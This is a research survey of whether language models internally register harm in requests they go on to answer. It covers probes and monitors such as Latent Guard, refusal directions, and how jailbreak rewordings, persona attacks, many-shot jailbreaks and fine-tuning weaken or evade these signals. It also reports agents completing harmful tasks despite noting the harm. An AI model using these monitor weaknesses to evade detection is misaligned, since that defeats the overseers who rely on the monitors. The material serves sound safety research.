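If a model's internal states indicate harm even when it answers, a developer could use them to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request when its harmfulness score is above zero. It needs about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the centres. It adds almost no computation, because the model already calculates the hidden states, and it can flag a request before the reply begins.

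They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a later, 8-billion-parameter version of the Meta classifier that Ren and colleagues used. Each cell below shows Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's, in percent.

| Test cases | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Persuasive rewordings that succeeded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
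| Adversarial templates that succeeded | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Optimised added text that succeeded | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The top row is the most relevant to this view because it covers plain requests that the models should have refused. Nearly all of them looked harmful inside Llama 2, but more than 40 percent looked harmless inside Llama 3 and Qwen2. By this measure, then, a failure to act on recognised harm can't account for every mistake. A different cut-off might catch more of the harmful requests but also raise more false alarms.

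The comparison also favours Latent Guard. Zhao and colleagues drew the answered harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, a set covering many kinds of harm, and used refused requests from the same set to help define the harmful centre. Llama Guard 3 was given no such examples, and Latent Guard did much worse on data unlike its own.

*SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model that can skip some of its layers and trained a linear probe at each layer to detect harmful intent. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 detected harmful intent but the model still gave a harmful answer. Running or skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, although two automated judges agreed on only six such cases.

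### After refusal is trained away

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models still recognise harmful requests after being trained to accept them. They fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them.

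This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the models' behaviour changed a great deal while the internal measure stayed almost constant. However, the training only taught the models to answer harmful requests and put no pressure on them to change how they represented harm. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard could train the model to evade it.

Reblitz-Richardson traced how moral judgement and refusal developed in OLMo-3, an open model for which Ai2 publishes versions from different stages of training. Directions in the model's activations that separate moral from neutral stories formed early in pre-training and had almost stopped changing by the end, when their cosine similarity with those in the final pre-trained version was 0.999. Safety and instruction training later rotated these directions by about 40 degrees but did not remove them. The refusal direction had a cosine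 similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pre-trained model, so later training seems to have created most of it. Erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero and left moral judgements about as accurate as before.

A further experiment on OLMo-3 swapped parts of the model's internal activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping the moral directions reproduced about two thirds of the full effect on moral judgement, but only a quarter of the effect on refusal. Refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and much of what the model represents about right and wrong seems not to affect it. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference between the two effects.

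Llama 3.1 was an exception. Its refusals drew on moral content about as broadly as its moral judgements did, and erasing refusal lowered the accuracy of those judgements from 75 to 60 percent, so recognising wrongdoing and refusing to help are not fully separate in that model. The evidence that refusal is a shallow habit on top of a deeper understanding therefore comes mainly from OLMo-3. The experiments also tested moral stories more than the kinds of request where safety gaps appear.

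### Larger models and reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues studied models of 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, and warned that their findings might not hold for larger ones. The separation between the two positions has since held up well. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reproduced Latent Guard exactly and tested it on the Llama 3 model that Zhao and colleagues had used and on 14 newer models with up to 32 billion parameters.

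The main test uses requests that one model refuses and another answers. If a score depends only on the request, both models will rank these requests in the same order. Because the models' decisions are opposites, an order that matches one model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.6 matches the other's with an AUROC of 0.4. The test statistic is the sum of the two AUROCs minus one, so in this case it is zero. It is above zero if each score follows its own model's decisions. For comparison, the statistic was between 0.45 and 0.49 when the score was each model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

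The scores at the end of the request were largely independent of each model's decision, while scores at the last closing token followed it. This stricter test supports the central claim of Zhao and colleagues. However, a score can be independent of the decision and still be inaccurate. On reworded requests, Latent Guard at the end of the request was worse at ranking harm than a classifier based only on which words a request contained.

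Reasoning models are a harder case because they write out a chain of thought before they reply and can change course along the way. Reblitz-Richardson found separate signals of harm and refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmful and harmless averages were about five standard deviations apart, and the harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the later refusal direction. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found refusal directions in four open reasoning models. Erasing these directions made the models more compliant, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and also damaged their general abilities.

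In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a signal that fails to reach the answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of a model's reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop.

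Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small share of attention heads that pushed against refusal. Disabling 3 percent of the heads brought attack success rates below 10 percent in the poorly aligned models, without any new safety examples. This shows that the models could refuse many requests they had been answering. The probe's training examples contrasted refused harmful requests with ordinary conversations, so the signal it detected during the reasoning could represent harm as well as refusal, as could the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

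### Rewordings that hide the harm

The view is weakest when rewording a request also changes the model's internal judgement of whether it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewordings led the model to represent harmful requests internally as harmless, while most of the other attacks they examined mainly weakened the refusal signal. In Llama 2, Latent Guard missed more than half of the persuasive rewordings that succeeded.

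*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1. Requests that assigned the model a persona kept the harm signal but suppressed refusal. Automated rewordings suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both. Only the persona attacks clearly show a model recognising harm in a request and failing to refuse it. Automated rewording is closer to natural distribution shift, and the model apparently missed the harm in the reworded requests.

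The signal often returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues found a second pair of directions by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. By this measure, answers to the persona attacks and automated rewordings looked much like other harmful answers, but answers to the disguised programming tasks gave a weaker signal. The researchers found the same basic structure in five model families and in Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

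They conclude that a model can recognise harm in its own answer after missing it in the request. This extends the view to some reworded requests, but it also changes the claim. The model has already begun to help by the time it recognises the harm, and noticing harmful instructions in a half-written answer is easier than seeing where an innocent-looking question will lead.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to link the two signals, so that recognising harm in the request or the answer would also activate refusal. If a missing link causes the failures, this training should work wherever the model recognises harm. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 in percent, and lower is better in every row. Ordinary refusal training used the same data.

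| Test | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewordings | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Disguised programming tasks | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |

As the view predicts, linking the signals helped least with the disguised programming tasks, where the models had shown little sign of recognising harm. However, ordinary refusal training did almost as well as linking on both kinds of rewording, so these results do not show that a missing link caused those failures. The results could also support the case for broader safety training.

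The clearer advantage of linking the signals was that the model refused fewer harmless requests, and the same pattern appeared in a Qwen2.5 model. This fits the idea that the method teaches a model to refuse because of harm rather than alarming words. But the training also penalised changes to how the model answered harmless requests. Ordinary refusal training had no such penalty, which could explain part of the difference.

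### Recognition when asked and when acting

Researchers can also study recognition by questioning a model instead of examining its internals. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open-weight models on how well they identified a harm and on how much harmful guidance they gave about it. The share of cases in which a model identified the harm and still gave harmful guidance ranged from 4 percent for trafficking to 79 percent for surveillance. For example, a model may condemn mass surveillance in one answer and design a surveillance system in another.

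The wide range suggests that recognising harm leads models to refuse on some subjects but not on others. Trafficking is a crime that safety training probably covers well, whereas many surveillance systems are legal and sold openly. A model may classify surveillance as harmful but not classify a request to design a surveillance system as one it should refuse. Some apparent failures to act on recognised harm may therefore be disagreements about which requests a model should refuse.

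*SEAM* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) in situations where the harm was apparent only by combining facts from different screens. When shown all the relevant pages and asked for a judgement, models that reasoned first recommended stopping in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and only 9 to 15 percent of matched harmless ones. Yet agents often completed harmful tasks, sometimes after noting the harm in their own reasoning.

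The study also asked agents for a judgement just before the final step, which reduced harmful completions by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The agents said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the current page, but in only 2 to 14 percent when they had read it several screens earlier. Many agents no longer recognised the harm when they acted, even though the same models could recognise it when shown all the pages together.

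Something similar might happen in the multi-turn conversations that Ren and colleagues used. A model might recognise the harmful purpose if someone showed it the whole conversation and asked, but miss it while answering the fifth question. Linking recognition to refusal would not prevent that failure.

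## Whether signals of harm inside a model hold up on unfamiliar inputs

A tool that detects harm from a model's hidden states can help with safety gaps only if it works on requests unlike the examples that defined it. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, did much worse on data unlike its own examples. Sceptics think probes mostly learn the wording of harmful test sets. If so, the evidence that models recognise harm in requests they answer is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from probes and averages fitted to a few test sets.

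### Probes trained on one harmful dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden state of each prompt's last token in the last layer. When the training and test prompts came from the same sources, the classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate.

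They then trained each probe on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested it on three sets it had not seen: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged as harmful in three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
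|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Across all seven models, the probes caught between 0.0 and 30.5 percent of HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent of AdvBench. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the harmless Dolly prompts, so a badly placed cut-off does not seem to fully explain the missed prompts.

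Safety training made little difference to the probes' detection rates. On AdvBench, the probes detected 33 to 47 percent of examples in three models that had only been pre-trained, and 34 to 43 percent in the chat versions of the same models.

### Three tests for superficial patterns

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which never see a model's hidden states and only count how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar sources was 84 to 100 percent, and mostly above 95 percent. A high score on such data therefore doesn't require any understanding of harm, although this doesn't prove the probes relied on words.

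In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while preserving grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded the new prompts in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them.

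Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the style of instruction. However, they had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some rewrites were probably odd sentences, unlike anything in the harmless training data. Rewording them would have removed both the oddness and the style, and either change could explain the recovery.

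The third test used harmless questions from XSTest that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of them. This is good evidence that vocabulary influenced the probes, because people wrote the questions to be harmless and natural.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail even when the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 3 for questions and 0 for instructions. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless one is an instruction. Subtracting the harmless average, (0, 0), from the harmful average, (1, 3), gives the probe's direction, (1, 3). A prompt's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, so harmful prompts average 10, harmless ones average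 0, and the midpoint is 5.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (in training) | (1, 3) | 10 | harmful |
| Harmless instruction (in training) | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Harmful instruction (new) | (1, 0) | 1 | harmless |
| Harmless question (new) | (0, 3) | 9 | harmful |

The probe gets every training example right and every new kind of prompt wrong, although the first entry alone would have classified all four correctly. A similar error may explain the worst results above. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, Alpaca mostly of instructions, and AdvBench of harmful instructions. Probes that had partly learned to tell questions from instructions would miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench and wrongly flag Dolly's many questions as harmful.

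Wang and colleagues also think that the probes are at fault, because the models did well when asked directly. Three of the models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench and almost all the harmless prompts. But these are the easy cases, and the reported scores don't cover the rewrites or the XSTest questions, so it is unclear whether the models would pass the tests that the probes failed.

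Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites clustered together. They take this as a sign that a prompt's structure shapes the hidden states more than its meaning does. But such a plot shows only the largest differences among the thousands of entries in a hidden state, so it could miss a smaller difference that marks harm.

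Wang and colleagues may also have read the hidden state at the wrong position. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last closing token that chat software adds. Wang and colleagues describe using the last token of the instruction and don't mention a chat template, the standard wrapping that includes those closing tokens. If they used a template, they may have read refusal instead of harmfulness. If they didn't, they read the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, but did not present the prompt as a chat message.

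Neither possibility easily explains the missed requests. Chat models usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests, so a probe that had learned to detect refusal should have caught most of HarmBench too. It might also have flagged XSTest questions that the model was about to refuse, but Llama 3.1 refused few XSTest questions when Chua and colleagues tested it. The choice of layer also made little difference, with probes on the middle layer catching 32 to 46 percent of AdvBench and those on the last layer catching 34 to 43 percent.

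The HarmBench and AdvBench requests were also unfamiliar mainly to the probes, since the models' safety training very likely included similar requests. These failures therefore show that a probe fitted to one collection of plain requests may not work on another. They are weaker evidence about the requests that cause safety gaps, where the model's own training may fall short.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

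The two-entry example suggests adding harmful instructions and harmless questions to the training data, so that the probe has to use the first entry. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a much wider range of data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, just under half of them malicious. He wrapped the prompts in the chat template and read the last token of the user's message. He then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one. The table gives the AUROC with and without other examples from the test source in the training data.

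| Model | Source included | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order in about 1 of 250 pairs when it had been trained on prompts from the same source, and in about 1 of 11 when it had not. That is a serious drop in accuracy, but the probe still did far better than chance.

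Results on individual datasets show how much the training data matters. On the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 29 percent of HarmBench and 42 percent of AdvBench. Fomin's probe caught 43 and 91 percent, and it flagged only 0.4 percent of Dolly, while theirs flagged at least 5.8 percent. Fomin's probe may have done better on AdvBench partly because its training data included HarmBench, which contains similar requests, whenever AdvBench was left out.

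Missing 57 percent of HarmBench is still a poor result for plainly worded requests. At the last closing token, detection on HarmBench rose to 65 percent, but on a set of malicious emails it fell from 71 to 29 percent. The HarmBench result doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' account, which suggests that harm should be easiest to detect at the end of the request. One explanation is that models reliably refuse plainly worded requests, which would make refusal a good proxy for harm on this dataset.

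The average gap also doesn't measure natural distribution shift alone, because Fomin's datasets include plain requests, disguised ones and instructions hidden in documents. Results can also vary greatly between models. The probe caught 99 percent of one set of hidden instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and none of them in the smaller Qwen model.

Fomin looked for the cause by training another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using the hidden states, it was right 89 percent of the time, so a probe could easily rely on a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, and for prompts from these, knowing the source is enough to give the right answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar problem in a probe on an early layer, which separated two collections of harmless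 prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

To see whether probes actually used such shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. He used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that turns a hidden state into a long list of features that are easier to interpret. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w_j(−i) its weight after dataset i is left out, its retention is

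r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j.

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03, so it was useful mainly for that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts.

However, removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points out of 100, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also failed to close it. One of them removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy on missing datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals for harm and source seem to overlap, so deleting the source signal would probably also weaken the harm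 signal.

More varied training data may not reliably improve detectors either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of adding datasets to the training of guard models, which classify the text of a conversation. The added data consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but on other test sets it made little difference or even worsened performance. Probes read hidden states rather than text, so they could behave differently.

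Fomin's results also support the claim that a model can contain more information than a probe detects. When asked to judge requests, Llama-3.1-8B caught 86 percent of the plain harmful ones, compared with 70 percent for the probe, and raised fewer false alarms. On disguised requests, the model caught 60 percent and the probe 71 percent. All these scores come from fixed sets of prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that probes that do well on such sets can fail completely against deliberate evasion.

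### Where to read the signal

Some failures on ordinary inputs come from reading the hidden state at a token where it is temporarily disturbed. In David, Fomin and LeVi's *Latent Undertow*, a typo or missing punctuation mark rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.73 to 0.56 with the original). The model still interpreted the message correctly, and the disturbance had largely faded about ten tokens later.

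A probe that reads only one token is vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. With the cut-off set to allow 1 percent false alarms, about three common typos per message reduced one probe's detection of prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model processes) by 12 percentage points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the hidden state at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Training the probe on messages with typos reduced it only to 3.7 points.

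The added text could also be a useful instruction. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) told the model to classify the message, read the hidden state at the end of this instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that the model's reply to the user stayed the same. Like Fomin's earlier work, they trained and tested probes by leaving out one dataset at a time, using 13 datasets and three newer or similar models. The table gives the average change in AUROC, multiplied by 100, compared with no added text.

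| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the instruction doesn't seem to help by telling the model what to look for. Preparing to classify the message may instead make many of the message's properties easier for a probe to read, and the probe's training data would then determine which property it picks out. David and Fomin do not settle this question, and they do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

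The gains were larger than average on HarmBench, where probes had been weak. The malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUROC there from 0.81 to 0.91 in Llama, from 0.89 to 0.93 in Qwen and from 0.85 to 0.92 in Gemma. But in Llama, just telling the model to read carefully raised it to 0.88. The read-carefully instruction also lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63 on a set of attempts to extract a secret, so its average effect is close to zero.

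A working detector can tolerate few false alarms, because most messages are harmless. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the share of HarmBench requests that the probe caught rose from 24 to 45 percent in Llama, 31 to 47 percent in Qwen and 17 to 62 percent in Gemma. The wording of the labels mattered more at this limit. When the labels were A and B, detection of HarmBench requests in Llama fell to 4.5 percent. The method improves transfer to unfamiliar datasets, but even in the best case the probe missed more than a third of these plain requests.

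David and Fomin also measured how well the direction of maliciousness itself carried over between datasets. They subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of malicious ones, leaving out one malicious source, and tested whether the resulting direction separated that source from harmless prompts. Without added text, the AUROC was 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen. These figures give some support to the view that models represent harm consistently, though the researchers may have used the same harmless prompts to find the direction and to test it.

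In Gemma, by contrast, the directions for different malicious sources had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, and the AUROC was 0.74. The similarity rose to 0.90 after an instruction to classify. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 after any added text, even an unrelated fact, so this increase did not depend on asking the model to judge the message. The information was evidently available to the model, but it took a common form only after more text.

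### Long prompts and conversations

Most of these tests used short, single messages. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied the more varied inputs that Google receives. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The training data included short prompts and conversations, but no long prompts for most probes. The long test prompts contained a harmful request among large amounts of computer code, and comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

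The table gives the share of harmful inputs that each detector missed and, in the last column, the share of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

| Detector | Short requests missed | Long prompts missed | Conversations missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
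| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores every token and takes the average, which dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 1 and 900,000 harmless ones score 0, the average is about 0.0001. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but that did not prevent the dilution. The third probe computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the prompt matters much less.

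This comparison shows most clearly that a failed probe does not prove that a model lacks the relevant information. The model and its training were the same for every probe, but a better way of combining the token scores reduced the share of long prompts missed from almost all to 3 percent, without any long examples in training.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because the probe has more chances to raise one. One design that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones.

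Conversations remained harder, even though the probes had trained on some. The probe with windows missed about a quarter of the harmful conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many when asked directly, but it flagged 20 percent of the innocent conversations about security, compared with 11 percent for the probe. In the harmful conversations, simulated attackers escalated over several turns until their purpose was explicit. The conversations that Ren and colleagues used need not contain any explicit question, so a probe that looks for the most suspicious few words could do worse on them.

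Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Doing this for about 8 percent of inputs lowered the overall error.

### How earlier context changes the signal

All these detectors assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption by asking the same questions at different points. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trained a probe to tell factual answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They measured its success with a margin:

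margin = sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer].

If the probe gives the true answer to a question a score of 2 and the false answer a score of −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If an earlier conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2, and the probe now scores the false answer as more factual than the true one.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margin turned negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, which makes the result relevant to harm, though the researchers did not test a harmfulness direction.

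The first probe may have learned only which answer the model was about to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training. It then had to recognise facts with or without the opposite-day instruction. They replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which it came to describe itself as a god. The margin on questions related to the conversation turned negative again, even though other authors or models had written the conversations. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

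Harmful requests can shift in a similar way under attack. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden state of an unchanged harmful request moved towards those of harmless requests as more harmful examples were placed before it.

These studies did not measure the shift in the ordinary conversations that lead to safety gaps, where it could be smaller or absent. It would also be easy to overlook, because in the replayed conversations the probe still classified general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, about as well as before. A developer who used such questions to check the probe partway through a conversation would conclude that it was working, even if it was misclassifying questions about the subject under discussion.

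## Whether those signals predict which requests the model will wrongly answer

Even a signal that reliably detected harm on every input would not show which harmful requests a model will answer. A request's harmfulness depends only on the request, but whether a model gives harmful help also depends on the model, on chance in how it picks each token, and on the judge who labels the answer. Latent Guard and the probes that Wang and colleagues tested detect harmful requests, but to find a model's weak points, a developer would have to predict what the model will do.

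A score that detects harm perfectly can even rank outcomes backwards, as with these five requests:

| Request | Harm score | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.9 | Refuses |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.8 | Refuses |
| Harmful, reworded | 0.6 | Gives harmful help |
| Harmless | 0.2 | Answers |
| Harmless | 0.1 | Answers |

Every harmful request scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC for harmful intent is 1. Outcome AUROC leaves out the harmless requests and counts the harmful request that the model answered as the positive case. That request scores below both refused requests, so the outcome AUROC is 0.

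### Plain and reworded versions of the same requests

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in real models in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench and prepared a plain and a reworded version of each. The reworded versions used five fixed templates, which included presenting a request as role play or academic research. This is adversarial shift, because the templates are designed to get past a refusal. The researchers used the templates equally often on harmful and harmless goals, so that a score could not detect harm just by detecting a template. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

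The main score in the study measures attention. Many attention-based detectors read it at positions that depend on the prompt, so rewording a request changes where they read as well as what they read. Luo and colleagues avoided this by inserting three extra vectors at a fixed place before the user's message and measuring how much attention the last input token gives them. For attention head h in layer l, the response is

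z(l, h) = sum over the three inserted positions j of A(l, h, j),

where A(l, h, j) is the share of the last token's attention that goes to position j. If the shares are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the response is 0.06. A classifier combines the responses of 20 heads into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the vectors and the classifier on 2,000 prompts labelled safe or harmful, and the AUROC on new prompts from the same source was 0.985. Because the inserted vectors slightly change how the model behaves, Llama wrote all its answers without them.

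Rewording raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from 5 to 27 percent. It also lowered the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The average score of the harmful requests fell by about 0.22, making them look safer, while that of the harmless ones rose by about 0.03.

Among the 100 reworded harmful requests, the outcome AUROC was 0.220. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the failure had the higher harm score about 78 percent of the time. Other ways of reading the model gave similar results:

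| Score | Harmful intent, plain | Harmful intent, reworded | Outcome, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to inserted vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to inserted rare tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Leaning towards words of refusal | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3 reading the request | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

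The reversal also appears when no vectors are inserted, so the vectors can't have caused it. Llama Guard 3, which reads the text rather than Llama's internal activations, predicted outcomes no better than chance, but its predictions were not reversed.

### How firm the reversal is

With only 27 successes, the true outcome AUROC could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.34, all well below chance. Two of the five templates account for 21 of the successes, so most pairs consist of a success from one template and a failure from another, and some of the reversal may reflect differences between templates. When Luo and colleagues adjusted for each template's average, the AUROC rose to 0.333, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.44.

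The success labels are less certain. A second automated judge, Qwen3-14B, found only 14 successes, all among the 27. The outcome AUROC was 0.220 with either judge's labels, but no human checked the answers. In further tests with stronger attacks, agreement among three automated judges was low. One counted about 30 percent of plain refusals as successes, so the researchers left it out of their statistical tests. Random variation in the model's answers seems to matter less, since five new sets of answers gave outcome AUROCs between 0.175 and 0.257.

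The researchers repeated the test on two other small models, using a score computed from each model's own attention.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Reworded requests answered | Outcome AUROC, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 27% | 0.220 |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 70% | 0.470 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 10% | 0.078 |

The reversal is strongest in Qwen, but that figure is based on ten successes. Mistral answered most of the plain requests, so rewording had little effect on it, and its score predicted outcomes no better than chance.

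Luo and colleagues also ran seven automated attack methods against Llama. Combining these results with those for the three models gave an outcome AUROC of 0.313. The tests reuse the same 200 harmful goals, and the researchers estimate that all 23 results together provide only as much evidence as about two and a half independent ones.

The reversal was weaker in a larger sample. Llama gave harmful help on 133 of 350 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, a collection with much more varied wording, and the outcome AUROC was 0.359. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.625 on the same requests, but it was also the study's main judge of answers, which could inflate its score.

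### Why answered requests score lower

A model that refuses whenever its internal signal of harm is strong enough should produce a reversal, because the requests it answers would be those with weak signals. If the model recognised harm equally well in the requests it answered and the ones it refused, the outcome AUROC should be close to 0.5. If weak signals explain the reversal, the model failed to recognise the harm in many of the requests it wrongly answered, which is evidence against the view that models usually recognise it.

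But the score may have measured refusal as well as harm. Luo and colleagues read attention from the last input token, which in a chat format is normally a closing token. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal at closing tokens mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. A score read there could therefore be low because the model is about to comply, even if it recognised the harm a few tokens earlier. Mishra and colleagues found that the signal at the end of the request is largely independent of that decision, so a score read there might show no reversal, but it would not predict whether the model complies.

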